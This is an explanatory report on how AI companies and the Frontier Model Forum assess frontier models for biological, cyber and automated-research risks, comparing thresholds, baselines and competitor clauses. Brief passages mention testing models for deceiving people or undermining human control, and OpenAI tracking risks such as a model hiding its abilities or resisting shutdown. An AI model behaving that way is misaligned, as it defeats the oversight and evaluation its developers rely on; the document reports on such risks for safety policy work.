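# Frontier capability assessments: how AI companies and the Frontier Model Forum test the most capable models

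## What is a frontier capability assessment, and who carries it out?

In a frontier capability assessment, an AI company tests one of its most advanced models and analyzes the results to find out whether the model could enable severe harm. Severe harm here means a weapon that could kill very large numbers of people, a major cyberattack, or AI research that continues without human control. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as the newest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Companies generally assess these models before release and use the results to decide whether to release them and with what protections.

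A frontier capability assessment is a procedure that aims to determine whether a model has capabilities that could raise the risk of high-severity harm, especially to national security. This is the usual definition, and it comes from *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that six large AI developers fund and govern. The definition concerns what a model can do, not how often it would do it in ordinary use or who will use it.

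### Test scores and threat models

An evaluation is a single structured test of a model. Some evaluations are automated question sets that a company can run fairly quickly. Others need specialists who try to get dangerous help from the model, or volunteers who attempt a task with and without it. These take longer and cost more, but they give better evidence about what would happen outside the test. An assessment usually combines several evaluations with expert judgement about what the scores mean for risk.

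The judgement matters in biology, for example, because a test score alone does not show whether a model is dangerous. The research group SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test with a grant from a fund that the Frontier Model Forum now manages. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, the test has 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images, about how to troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. A new model that answered 60 per cent of them correctly might be dangerous, but it could also help virologists, who troubleshoot experiments every day for good reasons.

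To interpret the score, the company needs a threat model, which is an account of who might cause a given harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. One threat model might involve an attacker with basic scientific training who, in the opinion of virologists, would most likely fail in the laboratory because nobody is there to explain what went wrong. An AI model that troubleshoots as well as an expert could make the difference for that attacker, so the company needs to know how experts score on the same questions. A score of 60 per cent is worrying if experts average 50 per cent, but much less so if they average 90. The same score hardly matters if the attacker is a well-funded team that already employs virologists, and the test is irrelevant if the attacker plans to steal a weapon rather than build one.

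Companies borrowed threat modelling from cybersecurity and national security. According to the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report on risk taxonomy and thresholds, analysts can begin with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work back to the points where a model might help, or begin with what models can do and work forward to possible misuse. Good threat modelling combines the two. The analysts then fill in the detail using forecasting studies, expert surveys, workshops, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies. The resulting scenario specifies the attacker's tasks, the model capabilities that would help with each, and the other tools the attacker would need. The company designs its evaluations to fit that scenario.

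This is also where an assessment is most likely to go wrong. A company with a mistaken threat model can measure the wrong skill, however precise its tests are, and it has little past data to correct the mistake. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from records of how often components fail, but estimates of AI risk are mostly qualitative, and the numerical ones often come from asking experts.

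### What a capability assessment leaves out

The Forum's April 2025 report does not cover methods for testing safeguards or determining whether a model is aligned. Companies often publish the results of both kinds of test alongside capability results, and readers can easily confuse the three.

A safeguard is a measure that reduces the chance of harm from a capability the model has, such as training it to refuse certain requests or monitoring how people use it. Safeguard testing measures how hard it is to get past these measures, while capability assessment examines what an attacker could do with the model after getting past them. Because a refusal reveals almost nothing about what the model can do, the Frontier Model Forum considers it good practice to keep a copy for testing only that refuses less than the version the public will use.

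Alignment concerns whether a model tends to behave as its developers intend, while capability is what the model can do. A model could have a dangerous capability, such as being better at virology than most virologists, and still do well on safeguard and alignment tests because it refuses nearly every dangerous request and shows no sign of working against its developers.

These categories overlap in practice. Some developers use much the same procedures to test whether a model can deceive people or undermine human control, abilities that matter mainly because of worries about alignment. The most elaborate capability tests, which simulate a large part of an attack, can also be used to check whether the proposed safeguards would be adequate.

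### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The membership appears not to have changed since. The Forum's *Membership* page names these six companies, its December 2025 annual report shows one board member from each, and the dated list of announcements in its *Publications*, which runs to the end of July 2026, records no new members after Amazon and Meta. Several important developers are therefore not members, including Elon Musk's xAI, the chip maker Nvidia and every Chinese AI company.

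The Frontier Model Forum has 501(c)(6) status, the American tax category for business associations. Its *Our mission* describes three tasks: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum states that it does not lobby, but it answers government consultations and lists testimony to a US House subcommittee in June 2026 among its publications.

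Member fees pay for the Forum's work, and the sums are small by industry standards. The Forum reported operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. It also manages the AI Safety Fund, which supports outside research with about $12 million from the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants, and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in a second round in November 2025.

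The annual report lists four workstreams: biology, cyber threats, the security of AI systems themselves, and frontier AI frameworks, which are the company policies that give capability assessments their purpose. By June 2026, the site menu on the Frontier Model Forum's *Updates* page also listed a fifth, on nuclear risks. Capability assessments fall under the frameworks workstream. The Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page lists its aims as standardised evaluation protocols, metrics for capability assessments and methods for testing whether safeguards work.

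In March 2025 the member companies also signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and "capabilities of concern", so a company that finds something alarming in its own model has a way to warn its rivals. Sharing information through the Forum has commercial uses too. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used it to exchange information about Chinese competitors that train cheaper models on the outputs of American ones.

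### What the Forum's reports are, and who does the testing

The Frontier Model Forum's reports survey what its member companies do. The Forum does not test models itself, and companies do not have to follow its reports. It presents the April 2025 report as a field-wide snapshot, not a description of any one company's method, and says that other methods may be just as valid if they rigorously link evidence to conclusions about safety. The Forum's membership conditions come closest to an obligation. They require a company to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and support the Forum financially for at least three years.

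The companies test their own models. They choose the evaluations, run them or hire specialists to run them, interpret the results and decide what to do. Outside organisations now also test some models and review some of the companies' work.

The reports are good evidence of what six competitors are willing to call accepted practice. They are much weaker evidence that the practice is good enough, because the people who oversee the Forum work for the companies whose practice it describes. They also cannot show that a given company followed the practice with a given model. For that, readers need the system card, the report a company publishes with a model on its tests, their results and the model's safeguards.

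Three of the members want a body with more authority. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokerage firms (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) lists its likely tasks as setting standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. The three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, and had not explained what enforcement powers it would have.

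The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer that is not a member of the Forum, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His complaint was about who gets to write the rules. It has less force against the Forum, because the Forum's reports are not rules, but it would matter a good deal if a new authority turned those reports into requirements.

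The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a separate agreement and is also voluntary. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which are Forum members, are not on the list. The accord leaves each company responsible for developing its technology safely, and the signatories agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

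### Where the practice came from

Today's capability assessments grew out of frontier AI frameworks. A framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches one. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The research organisation METR published an early explanation of the idea the same month, and OpenAI released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year.

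All of these policies have an "if-then" structure, in which a company must take certain precautions if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. This lets a company commit in advance to measures against a risk that does not exist yet, without implementing them before they are needed. But the commitment is meaningless unless someone can tell when a model has the dangerous capability. Capability assessments are meant to determine this.

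At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies committed to publishing frameworks. By April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum counted 12 companies that had done so, including several non-members such as Cohere, xAI, Nvidia, South Korea's NAVER and the United Arab Emirates' G42. The frameworks were broadly similar, but companies carried them out in quite different ways. The Forum began its series of technical reports to narrow those differences, partly so that outsiders could compare companies' assurances.

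The report on capability assessments was the first in the series, published on 22 April 2025. Two more followed in June, one on risk taxonomy and thresholds and the other on safeguards. A fourth, on third-party assessments, came out in August, and a fifth, on advanced cyber risks, in February 2026. The Forum has also published shorter briefs on narrower subjects, including a July 2026 brief on testing models for weapons and cyber risks in several languages.

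### Which risks are in scope

Frontier AI frameworks cover a small part of what people worry about in AI. In the June 2025 report the Frontier Model Forum gives four features that mark out the risks for which a framework is especially valuable:

- **Heightened marginal risk.** The model must add something to what existing models and tools already make possible. If a search engine would serve the attacker about as well, the risk does not qualify.
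- **Severity and scale.** The harm would fall on many people or cost tens of billions of dollars. Developers share no exact figure. For comparison, the British government's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of economic damage.
- **Credibility.** There must be a believable path from the model to the harm. An unlikely path can still be credible.
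- **Velocity and irreversibility.** The harm could come at once, or be impossible to undo, so that a company could not count on noticing the problem and correcting it after release.

Credibility is probably the hardest of these to apply, because developers have little evidence about how AI-assisted catastrophes would unfold. The Forum also warns them against becoming too speculative.

There is rough agreement that three domains pass this filter. The oldest concern is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. People fear that a model would give a small group abilities that only a few well-resourced actors have had, more than that it would help a major state, which has its own scientists. The second domain is advanced cyberattacks. A model might find weaknesses in software, write the code to exploit them or carry out attacks on critical infrastructure. Testers usually look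 for either new kinds of attack that get past current defences or a steep fall in the expertise that a sophisticated attack requires.

Advanced autonomous behaviour is the least settled domain. It covers AI systems that pursue aims their developers never intended, and systems that improve themselves rapidly, for example by automating all of AI research and development. Rapid self-improvement worries developers partly because a sharp acceleration in AI progress would leave companies and governments less time to deal with weapons and cyber risks. Methods for assessing autonomous AI are young because, unlike weapons programmes and cyberattacks, it has no history for experts to study. The Forum says only that each member's framework includes risks in at least two of the three domains, so members may not all cover the same ones.

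### Three kinds of assessment

For any of these domains, a company can choose among three kinds of assessment, which differ in cost and in the strength of their evidence. A relative capability assessment compares the new model with one already assessed. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe to release, the company can infer that its biological risk is also acceptable. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can do the specific tasks that experts believe hold attackers back, such as guiding a novice through laboratory procedures. A threat simulation assessment has people carry out a large part of a threat scenario, with safe stand-ins for the dangerous parts, and measures how much better they do with the model than without it. The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical order, from least to most costly. A company can usually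 clear a model some way behind the frontier by comparison alone. A model that outperforms everything assessed before it is harder to clear that way, so the company looks for a bottleneck that the model wouldn't help attackers overcome, and runs a simulation if it finds none. In practice, companies often run different kinds in parallel or go back and forth between them, and may run a trial with volunteers early on to check that the bottleneck their experts named is real.

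## Which capabilities count as dangerous, and where do companies draw the line?

Companies draw the line at abilities that would let many more people cause a catastrophe, such as giving a science graduate enough help to make a biological weapon, or attacking a well-defended network without a human operator. The members of the Frontier Model Forum roughly agree on which abilities are dangerous. They differ on how skilled they assume the attacker is, how much help is too much, and what to do when a competitor is less careful.

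### Four ways to set a threshold

A threshold is a point, set in advance, at which a company must examine a model more closely or add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares four possible bases for a threshold: the computing power used in training, the estimated risk, the model's capabilities, and the outcomes the model could help bring about.

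Compute thresholds are the easiest to apply because a developer knows before training starts roughly how much computing power a model will need. Models that used more have usually been more capable. But better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computing power, and a very large model may have no dangerous abilities. The Forum recommends compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

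Risk thresholds are the most direct, because they limit the risk of harm itself. A company would state the highest probability it accepts of a harm of a given size. Aviation regulators do this when they set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but AI developers lack the historical data for it. The estimate would also depend on things the company can't observe, such as how many people want to build a weapon and how many of them could get the materials. Somebody would also have to decide how many expected deaths are acceptable, and the Forum thinks developers should not decide that alone.

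Capability thresholds are defined by what a model can do. Companies can test for an ability before release, unlike a probability of disaster, and abilities are a better indicator of danger than the size of the training run. The weakness of these thresholds is that the same ability can be much more dangerous in one setting than in another. For example, a model that only vetted hospitals can use poses less risk than an equally capable one that anyone can download.

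Companies that use outcome thresholds, such as Meta, start from a catastrophe, identify scenarios that lead to it, and test whether their model would make one of those scenarios possible. This approach suits abilities with both good and bad uses. For example, virology skill counts against a model only where it would help complete an attack. However, the company needs a realistic and fairly complete set of scenarios, and its tests won't cover an attack that nobody thought of.

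Most companies chose capability thresholds as a compromise between what they can measure and what they care about. In practice, these are closer to outcome thresholds than the name suggests, because companies usually define them by a harm the model could contribute to, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, rather than by knowledge alone, such as knowing a lot of virology.

### Two thresholds in sequence

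A company that finds a dangerous ability in its model doesn't have to abandon the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), frameworks typically use two thresholds in sequence.

The enabling capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model could enable severe harm if the company released it without extra safeguards. Google calls this a "critical capability level". Meta's example is PhD-level proficiency in biology, if that proficiency would help someone develop a biological weapon. Only models above the threshold need special treatment for that risk, namely a more rigorous risk assessment and probably stronger protection.

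A model that crosses the enabling capability threshold must then meet the acceptable deployment threshold, with its safeguards in place, before the company releases it or trains it further. For example, a model that can guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work has crossed the enabling capability threshold, regardless of its safeguards. The company may still release the model if it can show that its filters and account checks would stop nearly everyone who tried to get that guidance.

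At this second step, the company considers the model's abilities, how well the safeguards are likely to work, and how well the rest of society could prevent or absorb the harm. Meta rates a model's risk as moderate, high or critical based on how it plans to release the model, so a model that is acceptable as an online service might not be acceptable as a free download.

Companies describe when a model is acceptable to deploy much more loosely than they describe dangerous abilities. In mid-2025, OpenAI's test was whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Microsoft's was whether they "effectively reduce potential harms", and Amazon's was whether they "appropriately mitigate the risks". Each phrase leaves the decision to the company. That may be unavoidable while the evidence on safeguards is still new, but it means the release decision is imprecise even when the capability threshold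 is precise.

### Cyberattacks

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) sets out the six members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. The table below condenses the wording and leaves out Microsoft's two lowest levels. In the table, "uplift" means how much better people perform a task with the model than with only other resources. A "zero-day" is a software flaw that defenders don't yet know about, so no fix exists when the attack comes.

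| Company | Attacker | What the model would do | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled, for example with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | Help find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Not specified |
| Anthropic | Not specified | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Give enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Not specified |
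| Meta | Not specified; the two kinds of break-in are automated | Break into a company's systems from start to finish; exploit critical zero-days before defenders can fix them; cause widespread economic damage through fraud | Corporate systems and popular software with good security |
| Microsoft, "High" | Low to medium skill | Give meaningful uplift in highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Includes critical infrastructure |
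| Microsoft, "Critical" | Low skill, or expert and well resourced | Help a low-skilled attacker exploit major flaws, or an expert attack in new ways | Hardened targets, in the expert's case |
| OpenAI, "High" | Not specified | Automate whole operations, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | "Reasonably hardened" targets, for whole operations |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | None needed | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Hardened systems, many of them critical |

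Anthropic's entry is out of date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds, and none of them concerns cyberattacks. The policy sets only a minimum list of threats, so Anthropic can still assess cyber risk, but it no longer commits to a threshold for it. OpenAI's entry comes from the framework it adopted in April 2025. The company was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). For the other four members, the January wording is the latest that the Forum has compared, as its list of publications through July 2026 contains nothing newer on thresholds.

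The Forum sees agreement on two core thresholds: whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out a whole attack without human help. Its own table supports this only in part. Only Amazon and Microsoft specify how skilled the attacker is, and Amazon assumes the attacker already knows something about hacking. Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI include automation in their thresholds, though Amazon's covers only part of an attack. Members agree most widely on new vulnerabilities. All except Google mention finding or exploiting them, presumably because organisations can protect themselves against known flaws by installing updates.

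The differences could change the result for a real model. One model might be unable to run an attack alone but able to help a computer science student find and exploit serious new flaws in widely used software. It would probably cross Amazon's line, but it might not cross any of Meta's, because the student is doing part of the work. Another model might be able to break into an ordinary company's network by itself, but only if the company is months behind on its updates. It could do a great deal of damage, but Meta's threshold for break-ins requires a well-protected network, and OpenAI's "High" level requires a reasonably hardened target. There is also no agreed standard for what counts as well protected.

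Another gap is that most of the frameworks concentrate on people with little skill, although state-backed hacking groups can do the most harm. Microsoft's "Critical" level is an exception. The usual reasoning is that experts gain less from a model, but a small improvement for a very capable group could matter more than a large one for an amateur. The Forum also leaves open how to count small amounts of help given to many people. Ten thousand novices who each become slightly better at hacking might overwhelm defenders even if no single attack is catastrophic.

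In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the "Critical" cyber threshold, one of the highest levels. OpenAI concluded in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule this out. Even if two companies use the same threshold, one that acts when it can no longer show that a model is safe will act earlier than one that waits for proof that the model is dangerous.

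### Biological weapons

Agreement is stronger in biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that all six members' frameworks include a version of the same threshold, which the Forum calls "non-expert uplift". The threshold is whether the model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources available to them. Because people would also need a laboratory and dangerous materials, the Forum advises companies to treat the threshold mainly as a trigger for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

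The members describe the non-expert differently, and their labels can mislead. OpenAI's threshold concerns "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft calls someone with a science or engineering education "medium-skilled" and uses "low-skilled" for people with less, so OpenAI's novice may be roughly equivalent to Microsoft's medium-skilled actor. Google's threshold concerned a "low-resourced actor", a term that refers more to money and equipment than to education. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic also had separate thresholds for help to experts, who might use a model to develop something new.

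The companies also differ over what the attacker must achieve. Amazon drew the line at help that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. Meta's threshold required that small groups be able to carry out complex laboratory work, and in one scenario that they do so consistently. Google's required a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties. Anthropic gave the most detailed test in 2025. It compared what an attacker could do with the model to what the same attacker could do with the online resources of 2023. The attacker had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

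None of the members puts a number on "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help. Suppose 5 of 100 novices in a trial complete a laboratory task using the internet, and 10 of 100 complete it with the model. One company could report that the model doubled the success rate, and another that 90 per cent of people still failed. Neither report would contradict the wording of the thresholds, and the Forum acknowledges that this makes companies' results hard to compare.

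Anthropic has since changed its biology thresholds. The 2025 wording covered help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The current threshold for known weapons covers only chemical and biological weapons, and the help must let people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain them and also deploy them. Read literally, the current threshold is narrower, since help with a single stage could have met the old one. It also requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

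Anthropic's second biology threshold concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team (one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes) could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds. The previous version of the policy dealt with help to moderately resourced state programmes. The new test focuses more closely on the scarce expertise that a model would supply.

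### Automated AI research

For AI research, companies have to assess how much a model speeds up their own work. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement in the framework OpenAI adopted in 2025 if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The baseline is how those researchers worked in 2024.

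A company can meet Anthropic's threshold in two ways. Either its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five, or AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research. For the acceleration to count as dramatic, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

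"Twice the rate" is more demanding than it may sound, because progress multiplies from year to year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain (3 × 3). Two normal years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A company progressing at twice the rate would achieve that in one year, not an 18-fold gain (2 × 9).

It is also different from doubling researchers' productivity, since some of the extra work may not lead to better models. METR spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. But benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The benchmark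 figure is the better evidence because it bears on the threshold, and because the productivity figure came from informal polls and interviews. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

An estimate of 1.9 with such a wide interval does not show whether the company is above or below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, concluding from her colleagues' findings that the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

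Anthropic then announced in a stock market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this judgement on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had concluded in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers expected acceleration. This also makes the AI research threshold quite unlike the one for biology. A company can test a single model's knowledge of virology, but to measure its own rate of progress, it has to look at a series of models and at how its staff use them.

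### Fixed and marginal baselines

Whether a model crosses any of these thresholds depends on what the company compares it with. A fixed baseline is the set of tools available in a particular year. OpenAI's 2025 biology threshold uses 2021, and Anthropic's used 2023. A marginal-risk baseline is whatever attackers can already use at the time of the test. In 2025, Amazon compared its models with other publicly available research and tools, Microsoft's baseline included models anyone can download, and Meta's included other frontier models.

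The choice of baseline can reverse a result. If a new model helps a novice exactly as much as a free model released last year, its uplift is large when measured against the tools of 2021 but zero when measured against last year's model.

A fixed baseline makes results from different years comparable and keeps the standard from slipping. As models and other tools improve together, each new model may seem to add little, even as a novice with a computer becomes far more dangerous than in 2021. Governments would want to know about this increase in risk even if no single company caused it.

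A fixed baseline puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Suppose the free model in the example has no safeguards. A company that follows the baseline must still pay for filters and monitoring, turn away some legitimate biologists and perhaps delay its release. It loses customers, and the public gains almost nothing because an attacker can use the free model instead. The Forum doubts that developers could keep to a fixed standard for long unless the whole industry or an international agreement required it.

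A marginal-risk baseline avoids this problem but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose companies may release any model that adds less than 5 per cent to the existing risk. If ten models come out in turn and each adds 2 per cent, every release follows the rule, but the increases compound and the risk rises by about 22 per cent.

If the same 5 per cent limit had been measured from the original starting point, the third release would have failed, because three increases of 2 per cent compound to 6.1 per cent. The ten models could also come from five companies releasing two each, and each company could truthfully say it had added very little. One reckless company can raise the baseline for everyone, since a release that adds 20 per cent makes the next equally dangerous model look harmless.

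Real risk estimates are far too imprecise to detect a 2 per cent change, which makes the problem worse because a company could easily mistake a small increase for none.

Companies can combine the two baselines by using a different one at each step. OpenAI and Anthropic both used a fixed year as the baseline when deciding whether a model had a dangerous capability, then allowed for what competitors were doing when deciding which safeguards it needed. This is probably better than using one baseline for both steps, because the fixed baseline shows how far abilities have risen and the marginal one reflects how much a single company can do about that rise.

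Anthropic's current policy makes it harder for the company to rely on marginal arguments without disclosing them. Its published risk reports must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead, it must publish how its safeguards compare with competitors' and how that affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. These rules would not prevent risk creep, but they would give outsiders a better chance of seeing it.

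### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

In June 2025, three members had clauses letting them relax their safeguards because of what other companies did. OpenAI could lower its requirements if another developer had verifiably released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. It first had to confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic could reconsider its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures. It promised to stay more cautious than that developer and to press for regulation. Google's provisions were looser. Its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and it might adjust its security if a model was not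 meaningfully more capable than widely available models that had caused no severe harm.

Anthropic removed its clause because it replaced the commitments that the clause qualified. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. Since version 3.0 (February 2026), Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

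Competitors still matter under the new policy, but the clauses now work in the opposite direction. They bind Anthropic to stricter conduct in certain circumstances:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
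- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These commitments leave out the important case where one serious competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic may still choose to delay in that case, and says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances. The November announcement makes this a practical question, because the AI research threshold determines which models the promises of delay cover.

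OpenAI's clause comes from the framework that the company set out to replace in August 2026, so it may not appear in the new version. Google's provisions come from version 2.0 of its framework, and they may have changed in a third version, which the Forum's January 2026 comparison draws on.

One argument for such clauses is that if one company stops while the others go on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses influence and the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic gives this as its main reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. Another argument is that if a company would abandon its promise under pressure, it is more honest to state the conditions beforehand. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by an Anthropic employee, notes that the policy had always included language about revising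 key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones.

The case against them is that each company can use the others as an excuse. If A relaxes its safeguards because of B, C can then relax its own because of A. The promise to stay slightly more careful than the worst competitor does not prevent this, because the worst competitor may be very careless. Companies also know little about one another's internal safeguards, and a company under commercial pressure has a motive to assume the worst. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

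OpenAI's requirement of a public announcement is a useful protection because it lets others dispute the claim. Its requirement that overall risk not increase meaningfully is less reassuring, because it tests only marginal risk, and a series of small relaxations could pass one at a time, just as the ten releases did. The clauses seem most defensible when the competing model is already public and equally dangerous, since little is left to protect. They are much harder to defend when a company relies on what it thinks a competitor is about to do.

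According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, frameworks like these served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. If lawmakers base their standards on company practice, a commitment may become harder to require by law once companies voluntarily weaken it.

### How the lines have moved

Companies can change their frameworks at any time. OpenAI first revised its framework in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels to focus on "high" and "critical". It kept three areas under regular assessment: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It put other risks, such as a model hiding its abilities or resisting being shut down, into new research categories.

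According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. These criteria are close to the Forum's four features, apart from "measurable". That criterion is practical, but it could exclude a serious danger because nobody has yet found a good test for it.

Anthropic has revised its policy more often, publishing five versions between February and July 2026 alone. The AI research threshold has changed the most. In March 2025 Anthropic split it into a lower level for models that could fully automate entry-level research and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but that this was getting harder to rule out and the judgement was more subjective than it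 would like. Two weeks later version 3.0 replaced the old policy. The current version has no separate threshold for automating entry-level research, although Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

The timing gives some support to the suspicion that Anthropic removed a threshold because its models were about to cross it, but part of the old requirement survived. If a model exceeded the lower level, the old policy would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. The current policy has a threshold for this danger, which applies to models that a company relies on heavily and gives extensive access to sensitive systems. A model can therefore cross it partly because of how the company uses it, even if its abilities have not changed.

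Later revisions made the acceleration threshold more exact. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that "double" referred to the progress of AI, not the output of researchers. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. The company wanted the threshold to capture the beginning of dramatic self-improvement, in which each advance brings the next one sooner. That aim is coherent, but the definition also excludes a case many people would find worrying, in which AI does most of the research and progress keeps its usual pace only because other sources of progress are running out. Even with the narrower definition, Anthropic announced four months later that it had met the threshold.

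## How can a new model be cleared by comparing it with an older one?

In a relative capability assessment, a company clears a new model by comparing it with an older one whose risk it has already judged acceptable. The comparison relies mostly on automated benchmarks, which are standardised sets of questions or tasks, so a company can finish the assessment within days.

### Two arguments for clearing a model

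One argument is that the new model is weaker than an older model the company judged safe without safeguards. If attackers could not do severe harm with the older model without safeguards, they should not be able to with a weaker one. The company then needs no evidence about the new model's safeguards.

The other argument is that the new model is about as capable as an older one that was safe only because of its safeguards, and that the company will use the same safeguards again. The company must then also show that the filters and refusals work as well on the new model as they did on the old one, because similar scores on biology questions are no evidence that they do.

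Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 was much less able at cybersecurity tasks than Anthropic's current Opus models in the company's tests, which is the kind of finding the weaker-model argument needs. It would justify releasing Sonnet 5 without cyber safeguards only if Anthropic had also judged the Opus models safe without them. The announcement also describes Sonnet 5's overall performance as close to that of Opus 4.8, so a comparison on general benchmarks could have missed the gap in hacking ability.

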